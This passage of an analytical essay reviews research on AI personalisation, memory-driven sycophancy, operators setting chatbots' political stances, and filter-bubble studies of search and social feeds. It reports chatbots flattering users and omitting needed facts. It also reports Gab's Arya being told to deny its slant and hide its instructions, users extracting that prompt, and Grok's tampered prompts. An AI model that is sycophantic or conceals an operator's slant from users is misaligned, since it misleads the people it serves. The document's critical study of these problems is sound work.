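| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

A short profile had a much larger effect on three of the models than the conversations it was based on, even though it contained less information. Jain and colleagues suggest this was because the prompt with the profile also included an instruction to personalise the answer. Some models also became more agreeable when the researchers added unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the user. The rise was 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

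Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found a more mixed pattern in nine models. When given invented descriptions of users, covering traits such as age, education and personality, the models became more emotionally validating and deferential. But they also became less likely to accept the user's framing of a problem when giving personal advice, and more open to the user's position in debates. In ten-round debates between two copies of one model, the defender abandoned its position significantly more often when its opponent argued from invented personal experience. On questions with known answers, personalisation didn't systematically make models agree with errors. Their agreement depended instead on whether the user challenged the answer.

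Both teams found that information about a user can make a model more accommodating, but their results differ on whether it stops the model from criticising the user. Kelley and Riedl also used posts from the Reddit forum in which members had blamed the poster, and personalisation didn't change how much responsibility the models assigned. The most likely explanation is that Kelley and Riedl didn't tell the models how to use the description, whereas Jain and colleagues told them to personalise. The profiles also differed: one team used real students and the other used random combinations of traits. Giving the same models both kinds of profile, with and without the instruction, could separate these explanations.

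Other evidence is closer to Jain and colleagues' findings. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* reports that user profiles and retrieved memories consistently worsened sycophantic bias across 13 models. But GPT 5.1's stable results in the table suggest that developers can prevent at least some of this.

### When memory reveals someone's politics

A model can be agreeable without any information about a user, but it can lean toward the user's party only if it has some clue to their politics. Jain and colleagues tested this by asking two models to explain a policy the US government could adopt on each of ten issues, such as abortion and taxes. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views on a four-point scale.

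On average, adding a student's conversations made no significant difference. The match improved only when the model could infer the student's views. Explanations scored between a quarter and half a point higher when the model inferred those views very accurately than when it couldn't infer them. Claude Sonnet 4 inferred views at least somewhat accurately for 45 percent of students, and GPT 4.1 Mini did so for 71 percent.

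This could help explain the small average effect in Princeton. ChatGPT's memory may have indicated the politics of some participants but not others. The average would then combine a larger shift for the first group with almost none for the second. The researchers could check this by asking ChatGPT to guess each participant's party and comparing the accounts where it guessed correctly with the rest.

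Jain and colleagues also report that students rated the explanations with and without context differently 48 percent of the time. That figure doesn't show how often context mattered, because the students never compared two explanations written without context. Two such explanations might have received different ratings nearly as often.

Even a memory with nothing political in it can change what an answer leaves out. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) found that stored preferences led models to omit information that users needed for a decision. A line about the user's background, such as low income or dyslexia, raised the share of missing information by at most 8 points, but a long memory alone raised it from 16 to 40 percent for a Gemini model. If Viktor once asked for shorter answers about plumbing parts, the assistant might later leave the exemptions out of its account of the driving charge.

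### How a small tilt could grow

Memory might also push answers toward a user's views over time. Viktor asks about the driving charge and gets an answer that slightly favors his view. He replies that the council is only after drivers' money. The assistant records in its summary that he distrusts the council's environmental policies, which is broader than what he said, and its next answer favors his view more.

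Two studies provide evidence for parts of this cycle. In *AI Pandering*, a study with simulated users, ChatGPT and Grok moved toward the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. Lampinen (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, shows that notes can influence unrelated tasks. Memories of users seeking emotional support made models' later judgments of mathematical work, arguments and poems more sycophantic, while memories of users describing harm from uncritical feedback made those judgments too harsh. The errors arose both when models wrote the notes and when they used them.

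A simple model shows how far the cycle could go. Let x be Viktor's own lean on an issue and m_t the lean in the assistant's memory after t conversations, where 0 means that it has recorded none. The answer tilts by k · m_t, and this tilt moves the view he expresses by c times as much. If each update replaces a share λ of the stored lean with his latest reaction, then

m_{t+1} = (1 − λ) m_t + λ (x + c · k · m_t)

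As long as ck is less than 1, the stored lean settles at x / (1 − ck). With x = 1, k = 0.5 and c = 0.2, the tilt in the answers rises from 0 to 0.56. It would have reached 0.50 even if the answers had no influence on Viktor, because the assistant was learning what he thinks. The feedback loop adds only 0.06. A tilt that grows over several months therefore doesn't prove that a loop exists.

Inaccurate summaries could matter more. If every update overstated Viktor's reaction by half, the tilt would settle at 0.88. In the model, his underlying opinion also stays fixed. If each answer changed it permanently, the tilt would have no such limit.

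Nobody appears to have measured this process in political answers over months. The Princeton audit lasted four days, and Jain and colleagues tested models only on conversations collected over two weeks. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political adaptation in single exchanges, acknowledges that such tests can't show how adaptation develops when a model has persistent memory.

The closest experiment, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), concerns relationship advice. It had 992 people talk to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Depending on the condition, the chatbot remembered earlier sessions, used answers from a survey or had no personal information. Participants' views of the chatbot's competence, usefulness and closeness to them changed mainly because they kept using it, whether or not it was personalised. A longer study of political drift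 would therefore need a comparison group that uses the assistant just as often but without memory.

### Measuring drift over months

Such a study could randomly assign volunteers to three groups for six months. The first group would use an assistant with ordinary memory. The second would use one that keeps writing memories but doesn't use them to answer contested questions. The third would use one with no memory.

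Each month, the researchers would put the same contested questions to every volunteer's assistant, twice with the stored memory and twice without it. For this test, they would use the memory in the second group as well. The assistant would have been learning about the users in both of the groups with memory, but only in the first could its tilted answers have influenced what they said next. If S₀ and S₆ are the average shifts toward the user's side at the start and after six months, the effect of the feedback loop is

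F = (S₆ − S₀) with ordinary memory − (S₆ − S₀) with memory withheld

The answers without memory would show how much had changed because of news or model updates. To separate the effect of memory from changes in search results, the researchers could follow *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), which varies what an agent remembers while keeping the question and the available search results the same. They would also survey the volunteers' opinions and compare the stored summaries with what people had said.

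Outsiders would struggle to run this test because asking the questions could change the memory. Temporary Chats don't create new memories, but they don't use existing ones either. A developer could avoid the problem by testing a copy of each volunteer's memory and then deleting the copy.

The study would also have to be large. Akbulut and colleagues aimed for 380 people per group to detect an effect of 0.30 standard deviations. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations in people's opinions would take nine times as many people, or about 3,400 per group.

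## May businesses set a model's political and moral stance?

Marta and Viktor can get different answers even from assistants that know nothing about them. Suppose Marta uses a cycling association's app and Viktor uses one from a traders' association, both built on the same model. Marta's app always recommends broad expansion of car-free streets, and Viktor's always recommends keeping current access. Each app treats its own users consistently, but the two apps contradict each other, and their users may not realise that an organisation chose the answer.

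### Three ways to change a stance

The cheapest way for a business to set a model's stance is the system prompt, an instruction that the business writes once and the software places before every conversation. Users normally see only their own messages and the replies.

With fine-tuning, the operator trains the model further on examples of the answers it wants. The slant is in the model's weights, so there is no instruction for anyone to find. In February 2025, the search company Perplexity used this method on R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 often refused questions about Chinese politics or repeated the government's position. Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, trained the model to answer questions about them, and released the result as R1 1776. Another company could use the same method to add a slant.

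An operator can also choose the documents the model consults. If eight of the ten reports in the traders' library oppose the street plan, a model that gives each view its due weight within that library will favour the opponents. Every citation may be accurate, so checking the citations won't expose the slant.

### The affirmative-action example

The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions by authority. From highest to lowest, the levels are root, system, developer, user and guideline. The rule that the model should take an objective point of view has only user-level authority, so developers and users can both override it.

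In the affirmative-action example, the developer's instruction outranks the default, so when the user asks for the model's view, the model says no and argues that affirmative action fights racial discrimination by discriminating on the basis of race. OpenAI marks a neutral reply as a violation, so the model must take the developer's side.

The same ranking applies to follow-up questions, so a developer's instruction not to present the other side outranks a user's request for it. Even the rule against lying is a user-level default, which a developer can explicitly override. In another example, a developer tells a bot called Fred to deflect questions about whether it runs on GPT-4, and the approved reply is that Fred isn't sure. By the same logic, a developer could apparently order the model to hide a political instruction. OpenAI warns that misleading people in this way may break its usage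 policies and that it can act against the developer's account, but it can do so only if it discovers the deception.

OpenAI trusts competition to discipline developers who impose overly restrictive rules on users. That may work for obvious restrictions, since someone whose app refuses to discuss taxes can switch to another, but it works less well for a slant that users don't notice.

The rules for ChatGPT itself are stricter. Third-party customisation must not introduce biases or omissions that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also commits the company never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products. OpenAI encourages other developers to follow its ChatGPT principles but does not require them to.

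Developers can still instruct the model to oppose affirmative action, because the revision of 29 October 2026 kept the permission behind that example. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that developers still direct their applications within OpenAI's boundaries, and that users direct the model subject to those constraints. Mowshowitz compared the two editions and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

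A business's instruction to take a stance may now be harder to detect. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model can take a side when asked and should otherwise approach questions objectively. Under the rulebook's 2025 edition, a flat "No" to a contested moral question suggested that somebody had changed the default. If the new rule covers requests for the model's own opinion, an uncustomised model could give the same reply.

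### What Anthropic lets operators change

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also makes political balance a default that operators can adjust. Claude should generally follow unusual instructions if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for them. Anthropic compares this to an employee following a manager's reasonable instructions.

But Anthropic gives users some protections that operators cannot remove. Claude should always tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why, so that they can look elsewhere. It should not manipulate them against their interests, help anyone act illegally against them, or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

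| Subject | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Political balance | Developers can override it | Operators can adjust it |
| Which model powers the product | A developer can order the model to claim it doesn't know | Claude can keep this confidential but should not deny being Claude |
| Honesty toward users | A default that developers can explicitly override | Operators can restrict what Claude reveals but cannot order it to deceive users in harmful ways |

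Anthropic's rules leave the affirmative-action case partly open. The constitution's honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, not to persuasive essays or roles that the user has set up. Claude's "No" can count as speaking in a role if the user knows that the app speaks for opponents of affirmative action, but it is much harder to reconcile with the honesty rules if the user thinks they are hearing an independent assessment.

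### Arya and Grok

Gab, a social network popular with the far right, built a chatbot called Arya to express its outlook. In 2024, users got Arya to reveal its system prompt, in which Gab instructed it to believe that the 2020 US election was rigged, that climate change is a scam and that accounts of the Holocaust are exaggerated. Gab also described Arya as unbiased and ordered it to keep its instructions secret. People who knew Gab might have expected a slant, but the company was telling its chatbot to claim it had none. The three beliefs are also factually false, so instructing a chatbot to hold them goes beyond any right a business may have to express its values.

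In February 2025, users found an instruction telling Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee and said the company had reversed the change.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. xAI said the next day that someone had modified Grok's prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company then began publishing Grok's system prompts.

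That July, xAI added an instruction telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It deleted the line within days, after Grok had praised Hitler. xAI apologised on 12 July and blamed outdated code, separate from the underlying language model, that had been active for 16 hours. If that is right, the main published prompt would not have been enough to predict Grok's behaviour.

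The New York Times measured the broader change by asking different versions of Grok 41 political questions. It reported in September 2025 that the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right by 11 July.

A company's views can also enter an answer without an explicit instruction. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving its opinion on a controversial subject. xAI said the model reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinion, so it looked for what xAI or Musk had said. The company added an instruction to rely on independent analysis instead.

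### Versions for different countries

Governments can impose a stance on every operator in a country. Since August 2023, China has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". DeepSeek's models have refused to answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and have repeated the government's position on Taiwan. Some of these restrictions come from training, so users in other countries can encounter them too, wherever the model runs.

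OpenAI says that localising ChatGPT may never override principles above the guideline level, except to comply with the law. The rule on objectivity is above that level, so a ministry's preference alone would not justify a slanted national version. But the rule that no topic is off limits is only a guideline, so a national version could apparently avoid some sensitive subjects without breaking the promise about localisation. However, OpenAI also describes refusing to discuss a polarising topic as a form of agenda.

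The legal exception leaves more room for one-sided answers. If a law requires one, OpenAI promises only to be transparent about significant changes to the model. A local user would know about the restriction but might not be able to get a balanced answer.

### US rules for federal purchases

The US government has set its own standard as a buyer. President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that models must answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" prohibits developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

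The order's rule applies in both political directions, although critics can point out that the order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma, which is hardly neutral language. On a plain reading, a federal chatbot with a hidden instruction to oppose affirmative action would violate the rule.

The White House budget office issued the detailed guidance, memorandum M-26-04, on 11 December 2025. New contracts for language models must require compliance with both principles, and agencies should amend existing contracts where feasible. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, information about the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. Agencies can ask for more, including details of system prompts and bias tests. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

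These rules cover only what the government buys, so they don't stop Gab from running Arya or a campaign from offering voters a partisan chatbot. They may still affect the wider market because the federal government is the technology industry's biggest buyer, as *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* points out. The article also reports OpenAI's estimate that less than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. That estimate covers OpenAI's own product, so it is little evidence about apps in which other developers have changed the model's stance.

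### The case for letting businesses have a voice

Newspapers endorse candidates, churches teach doctrine and campaigns argue for their side. Few people think these organisations should have to stop when they use software to do it. A Catholic charity's assistant that gave equal space to the case for abortion would serve neither the charity nor many of the people who chose its app. If model developers prohibited products that take a side, a few AI companies would decide how every organisation's assistant could discuss politics. Permitting them allows many voices to compete, which Fisher and colleagues list as one way to approximate neutrality.

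Critics reply that people know whose views they are getting when they open a newspaper or enter a church. A chatbot with a friendly name may not reveal this. If it answers questions about recipes and tax forms impartially, users will reasonably expect it to treat a question about immigration the same way. They may also take agreement between two apps as independent confirmation, even though both run on the same model.

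The critics' other complaint is that one AI company can sell opposite answers under different names. An advertising agency also composes arguments for its clients, and it can legitimately work for both sides as long as the audience knows who is paying. Supporters can compare the AI company to a printer that works for rival parties, which nobody expects to have a consistent political line, but the agency is the closer comparison because a printer doesn't write the leaflets.

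The critics are right to object when a business hides its chatbot's stance, but that doesn't justify banning partisan products. A charity that speaks openly as a Catholic organisation has a strong claim to have its chatbot express its views. A bank has no such claim if it presents its chatbot as a neutral guide to economic policy but secretly tells it to oppose higher bank taxes.

### Who owes users a consistent answer?

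Requiring the underlying model to take the same stance in every product would rule out the Catholic assistant and both associations' apps. It would also be hard to justify, because the organisations explicitly asked for different stances. Requiring consistency within each product is more reasonable. Everyone who asks the cycling association's app the same question should get substantively the same answer, whether they are a green voter or a conservative.

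Even if each product must be consistent, however, a publisher can still tailor answers to users' identities by running two products. Suppose it has one app that always supports the street plan and one that always opposes it, and uses targeted advertising to send 90 percent of green voters to the first and 90 percent of conservatives to the second. If we pick one user from each party, the chance that they get opposite recommendations is 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82. Each app is perfectly consistent, but the operator's instructions now depend on the user's identity, o(i), because identity affects which app the user gets.

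Choosing an openly partisan app is close to explicitly asking for partisan answers. But a publisher that assigns people to one of two apps based on their inferred politics, and presents both as impartial, should be accountable for the differences between the apps. Consistency therefore has to cover all the products that one operator presents as neutral.

The AI company, by contrast, should keep its own general assistant consistent and apply the same rules to operators with opposing views. If it lets one developer build a chatbot that opposes affirmative action, it should offer the same terms to another developer building one that supports it. An auditor could test this by submitting mirror-image system prompts and comparing how often the model follows each, how strongly it argues and how many caveats it adds.

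### Is disclosure enough?

Disclosure answers the honesty objection only if users see and understand it. A label such as "This assistant argues for the traders' association" next to a political answer helps users interpret it, but a sentence in the terms of service doesn't. Publishing the system prompt mainly helps journalists and researchers, and it can't reveal a slant from fine-tuning or the choice of sources. To disclose that kind of slant, an operator would have to describe the intended stance and publish test results.

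There is little direct evidence on whether users know that businesses can change a model's stance. The experiments on biased writing assistants, described earlier, come closest. Most participants didn't notice that the suggestions were biased or that they had been influenced, and warning people before or after they used the assistant did not reduce the shift in their attitudes. By contrast, warning people that ChatGPT favoured the other party's sources did make it less persuasive. This may be because the second warning identified a political opponent, while the first was about the assistant itself. If so, disclosure may give less protection to people who share the operator's politics than to people who already distrust the operator.

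Viktor might trust the traders' app more after reading its label. That is his choice, and the label at least lets him seek another opinion. But the label wouldn't excuse the association if its app invented figures about lost trade.

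## Does personalisation isolate people? Evidence from search and feeds

Viktor could get a one-sided picture of the driving charge even without a partisan app, because search engines and social media have long adjusted what each user sees. In his book *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the internet activist Eli Pariser predicted that this would isolate people intellectually and fragment society. Researchers have been testing the prediction since then, and their results offer some guidance on what tailored answers from AI assistants might do.

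The filter-bubble hypothesis combines three claims: systems show different people different things, this narrows the range of views each person sees, and the narrowing changes what people believe. Each claim can be true without the next. Google might give Marta and Viktor different results only because they live in different districts. Viktor might also read nothing but attacks on the charge and keep exactly the opinion he already had. The total effect is roughly a product:

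Effect on belief = (change in content caused by personalisation) × (change in belief per unit of content)

Suppose personalisation adds 5 percentage points to the share of articles Viktor sees that oppose the charge, and every 10-point increase moves his opinion by 0.1 standard deviations. His opinion then moves by 0.05 standard deviations. If either the change in what he sees or its influence on his opinion is close to zero, so is the overall effect.

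### What search engines show and what people choose

Search engines personalise their results only modestly. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), an extended version of a 2013 paper, examined the results of 200 Google users and 100 Bing users with a method designed to separate personalisation from other causes of variation. On average, 11.7 percent of Google's results and 15.8 percent of Bing's differed because of personalisation, which is one or two links on a page of ten. The share varied widely with the query and the position on the page. These figures don't measure political slant, since a personalised link could lead to a nearby shop.

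*Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022) compared the news that Google showed Americans in 2018 and 2020 with the news they chose to visit. Differences in what Google showed to different partisans were small and inconsistent, and came partly from users' search terms and demographics. Strong partisans differed more consistently in what they chose. On a scale where lower scores are further left, the news strong Democrats chose scored 0.10 lower than independents' news in 2018 and 0.03 lower in 2020, while the news strong Republicans chose scored 0.10 and 0.08 higher. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for users' other characteristics.

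Google may even bring people of different politics to the same news sites. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) placed participants on a political scale from 0 to 10 and calculated how much the visitors to each news site varied politically. The average variance was 2.92 for visits made without Google and 3.59 for visits through Google Search. This is the opposite of what the filter-bubble hypothesis predicts, but the comparison is observational, and people may search for different kinds of news than they read by habit.

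So for search, the weak point of the hypothesis is its claim that personalisation narrows what people read. If Viktor and Marta see the same ten links and he opens only the three that attack the charge, he has narrowed his own reading.

### Experiments with social media feeds

Feeds give the software more control than search does, because users see a stream of posts without asking for anything. During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to test several changes to the feeds. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced the usual algorithmic feed with one that showed the newest posts first. People then spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook, but their political attitudes didn't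 detectably change.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* tested the echo-chamber idea more directly by reducing how much participants saw from sources that shared their politics. That didn't change political attitudes either, and nor did reducing reshared posts, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

Two later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved an index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, the share with a negative view of Ukraine's president rose from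 33 to 41 percent. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

The researchers also found that the algorithm promoted political activists and demoted news organisations, whose share of posts was 27 percent in the chronological feed and 11 percent in the algorithmic one. It also promoted conservative posts to users of both parties. Conservative posts made up 5.4 percent of the political posts Democrats saw in the chronological feed and 9.3 percent in the algorithmic one. The algorithm therefore showed Democrats slightly more of the other side's content, whereas a filter bubble would show them less. Its effect was closer to that of giving everyone the same slanted answer, although most of the change in opinion seems to have been among Republicans and independents.

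*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) changed the amount of hostile content instead. A browser extension used a language model to find political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as animosity toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. For a week during the 2024 election campaign, the extension moved these posts down some participants' X feeds and added more to others'. The 1,256 participants then rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Ratings rose by 2.1 degrees with fewer hostile posts and fell by 2.5 with more, relative to people whose feeds hadn't changed. The researchers compare each shift to about three years' change in American polarisation. *Science* published the final version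 in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

| Platform and year | Change to the feed | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Newest posts first | None detected |
| Facebook, 2020 | Less from like-minded sources | None detected |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm switched on | Opinions 0.12 standard deviations more conservative, no change in hostility |
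| X, 2023 | Algorithm switched off | None detected |
| X, 2024 | Fewer hostile posts | 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party |
| X, 2024 | More hostile posts | 2.5 degrees cooler toward the other party |

Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier studies of YouTube's recommendation algorithm that, like the research on search, found little sign of filter bubbles.

### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is that the Meta experiments removed something people had already used for years. On X, the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after users returned to the chronological feed. Among participants who had started with the chronological feed, the share of posts by conservative accounts in that feed ended up 9 percentage points higher for those assigned to the algorithm than for those who never switched. An experiment that only turns an algorithm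 off would miss this lasting influence. Lack of data doesn't explain why switching the algorithm on and off had different effects on X, because the test of switching off had about three times as many participants. However, users had chosen their original feeds, so the two groups may also differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

The experiments also changed different things. Reducing posts from like-minded sources can still leave many hostile posts from other sources. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts directly and found an effect on feelings toward the other party. Gauthier and colleagues changed the whole feed and found an effect on opinions about current events, but not on those feelings or on party loyalty, which they suggest may be more rigid.

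None of these experiments can rule out slower effects. A week or even seven weeks is short compared with the years people spend on a platform. Comparing randomly assigned users also misses anything that affects both groups, such as politicians writing angrier posts because an algorithm gives such posts more reach.

### From a list of links to a written answer

A search engine ranks pages that other people wrote. If it moves two articles against the driving charge to the top of Viktor's results, he can still see the articles in favour further down. An assistant writes the answer itself, so if it tailors that answer to Viktor, it can leave out the arguments in favour with no sign that anything is missing.

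The reassuring results from search are therefore weak evidence about tailored answers. In search, people had a mixed list to choose from and mostly narrowed their reading themselves. We can't infer from that what they would believe if the software had already chosen for them. When the answer is shared, having the software choose is an advantage, because a summary with both sides shows Viktor arguments he would never have clicked on.

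How much assistants personalise also matters. They may currently do so only a little, since memory tilted ChatGPT's political answers only slightly in the Princeton audit. But that personalisation could influence users more than a feed's does, because a conversation responds directly to their doubts and objections.

### How people question a chatbot

Users still choose what to ask an assistant. In *Generative Echo Chamber*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) had 115 Americans research one of three controversial topics, such as universal health care, and write a short essay. Some used an ordinary search engine and others a chatbot based on GPT-4, with or without references. For each topic, all the systems drew on the same 47 documents.

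The share of queries that supported a participant's existing view exceeded the share that went against it by 1.5 percentage points with web search, 15.0 with the chatbot and 16.2 with the chatbot that gave references. Conversational questions tend to be longer and more opinionated than keywords, which leaves more room for bias.

That comparison makes web search look better than it was, because its users also chose which results to open. On average, they clicked on 4.48 articles that agreed with them and 3.28 that disagreed. The difference is 15 percent of those clicks, about the same as the gap in the chatbot users' queries. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that chatbot users may do some of the selecting in their questions that they would otherwise do when choosing results.

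Participants' opinions and essays didn't differ significantly between the systems. But when participants later read one article on each side, chatbot users more strongly preferred the one they agreed with. Agreement with the two articles differed by 1.8 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale after using a chatbot, and by 0.8 after web search.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave 148 more people chatbots that favoured or opposed their existing views. The gap in queries rose to 43 percentage points with a chatbot that agreed with them, compared with 16 for a neutral one. The opinions of people whose chatbot agreed with them also moved 0.27 points further in the direction they already leaned, on a six-point scale, while opinions in the neutral group did not move. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). A chatbot that disagreed with users did little to make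 their queries more balanced. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the tendency to ask leading questions comes from users, so it may well persist with newer models.

These results show a limit of consistency across users, which allows different answers to different questions. If Viktor asks how the charge would hurt tradespeople and Marta asks how it would clean the air, each may still get a one-sided picture. A developer could counter this by having the assistant answer the question and then briefly mention the main consideration on the other side, whoever is asking.

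### Sycophantic chatbots and extreme opinions

In three experiments with 3,285 people, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested how one-sided answers affect beliefs (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*). Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, participants discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to validate the user's view, told it to question that view, or gave it no special instructions. A control group talked to it about cats and dogs. The later experiments added newer models and the topics of abortion, immigration and health care.

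After a short conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, participants held more extreme opinions and felt more certain of them. Disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

In the third experiment, some chatbots gave one-sided facts, while others only agreed or disagreed with the user. The one-sided facts caused most of the effect on opinions, whereas validation made the conversation more enjoyable. This supports the distinction between substance and manner. An assistant could probably be warm toward Viktor without hardening his views if it gave him the same facts and arguments it gave Marta.

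Ordinary models are less one-sided than models instructed to agree. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, note that the standard models in Rathje's experiments had no effect on attitudes. Their own experiment had 1,500 participants and covered 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then made their choice after talking to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one or none at all.

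Conlon and Schwardmann define polarisation as the difference between the average choices of people who initially leaned in opposite directions. The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet it reduced polarisation by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. Of 249 researchers who had made predictions, 82 percent expected polarisation to increase.

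A likely explanation is that even an answer that favours the reader's view can contain more new arguments against that view than for it. Suppose an assistant gives Viktor five arguments against the charge and three in favour. If he already knew four of the five and none of the three, he has learned one new argument for his own view and three against it. This would also help explain why the results differ from those of Rathje and colleagues. Their sycophantic chatbots were instructed to validate participants, who probably knew the arguments about guns and abortion better than those about an unfamiliar investment.

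But the experiment doesn't show that tailoring is harmless. The more sycophantic chatbot reduced polarisation less than the ordinary one, and choices made with it were not significantly more or less polarised than those made without a chatbot. Sycophancy therefore cancelled some of the benefit of getting advice. The experiment didn't include a fully even-handed chatbot, which might have brought people even closer together.

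### Egorov and Sonin's model of political advice

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, August 2026), a theoretical paper, works out when accommodating advice distorts beliefs. In its model, the AI knows more than the user about some fact that matters to the user's decision. The AI aims both to be accurate and to make the user feel well off, so it has a reason to tilt its advice toward what the user would like to believe.

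A simplified version, which is not their own set of equations, shows the two kinds of damage. Let s be the true percentage by which the charge would cut traffic, and let the assistant report

m = a · s + t + e

where a is how strongly the report responds to the truth, t is the political tilt and e is random variation. An honest assistant has a = 1 and t = 0. Suppose instead that a = 0.5, with t = 0 for Viktor and t = 8 for Marta. If the true figure is 12 percent, Viktor hears about 6 and Marta about 14.

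Naive users take these figures at face value, so Marta and Viktor end up 8 points apart on a question of fact. Egorov and Sonin find that this mistake causes polarisation and radicalisation. Sophisticated users know the tilt and subtract it, but they still learn less than they would from an honest assistant. If the true figure could be 4 or 12, an honest assistant's two possible reports would differ by 8 points, while the accommodating assistant's would differ by only 4. Random variation can more easily hide the smaller difference. Greater sophistication helps people interpret the AI's messages, but it can also make those messages worse. Better-informed users get more informative, less tilted advice.

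The model's most surprising result is that an echo chamber distorts beliefs less in people whose beliefs already fit their politics, who might seem most at risk. In the model, the distortion matters most when political preferences and prior beliefs diverge. Suppose Marta wants the charge to work but suspects that it won't. An accommodating assistant could talk her out of a well-founded doubt. It would have less room to distort the beliefs of Viktor, who dislikes the charge and already thinks it useless.

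The result depends on the AI having the assumed aims. Preference-based training gives some reason to expect them, but real assistants also follow rules that the model leaves out. Egorov and Sonin propose a test in which researchers would vary a user's stated preferences and stated beliefs independently, then use the changes in the advice to work out how strongly the AI responds to the facts. Researchers wouldn't need to know or change the true state of the world.

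### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would have to measure all three parts of the filter-bubble hypothesis in the same people. Researchers could recruit people who have never used an assistant with memory, since the results from X suggest that earlier use may have lasting effects. They would randomly assign participants to one of three groups for six months. The first group would get answers whose substance is tailored to each person. The second would get answers with the same substance for everyone, adapted only in language and style. The third would use ordinary web search.

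To measure narrowing, the researchers would record the arguments that participants encountered, including those from news and friends. If A_M is the set of arguments Marta encountered and A_V is Viktor's set, their overlap is

O = |A_M ∩ A_V| / |A_M ∪ A_V|

If one person encountered ten arguments and another encountered eight, with six in common, they encountered 12 different arguments between them, so O = 6 / 12 = 0.5. Tailoring would isolate people if pairs from opposing parties had less overlap in the tailored group than in the shared group. An assistant that favours one side might make little difference to people who also read a newspaper.

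To measure the effect on beliefs, researchers would survey policy opinions, factual beliefs and feelings toward the other party, because the feed experiments found that these can change separately. If S is the average shift toward a participant's own side, the effect of tailoring is

S with tailored answers − S with shared answers

Comparing the tailored group only with web search could hide the harm from tailoring. Suppose people move 0.15 standard deviations away from their own side with shared answers, 0.05 away with tailored answers and not at all with web search. The tailored assistant would look better than web search, even though tailoring had moved people 0.10 back toward their own side compared with shared answers. Detecting a 0.10 effect would take as many people per group as the proposed study of memory.

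After six months, the researchers could switch half of the tailored group to shared answers and follow everyone for another three months. If the switched group's opinions stayed the same, as X users' opinions did when they turned off the algorithm, letting people turn tailoring off later would not be enough to undo its effects.

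## Do people trust a tailored answer more than a shared one?

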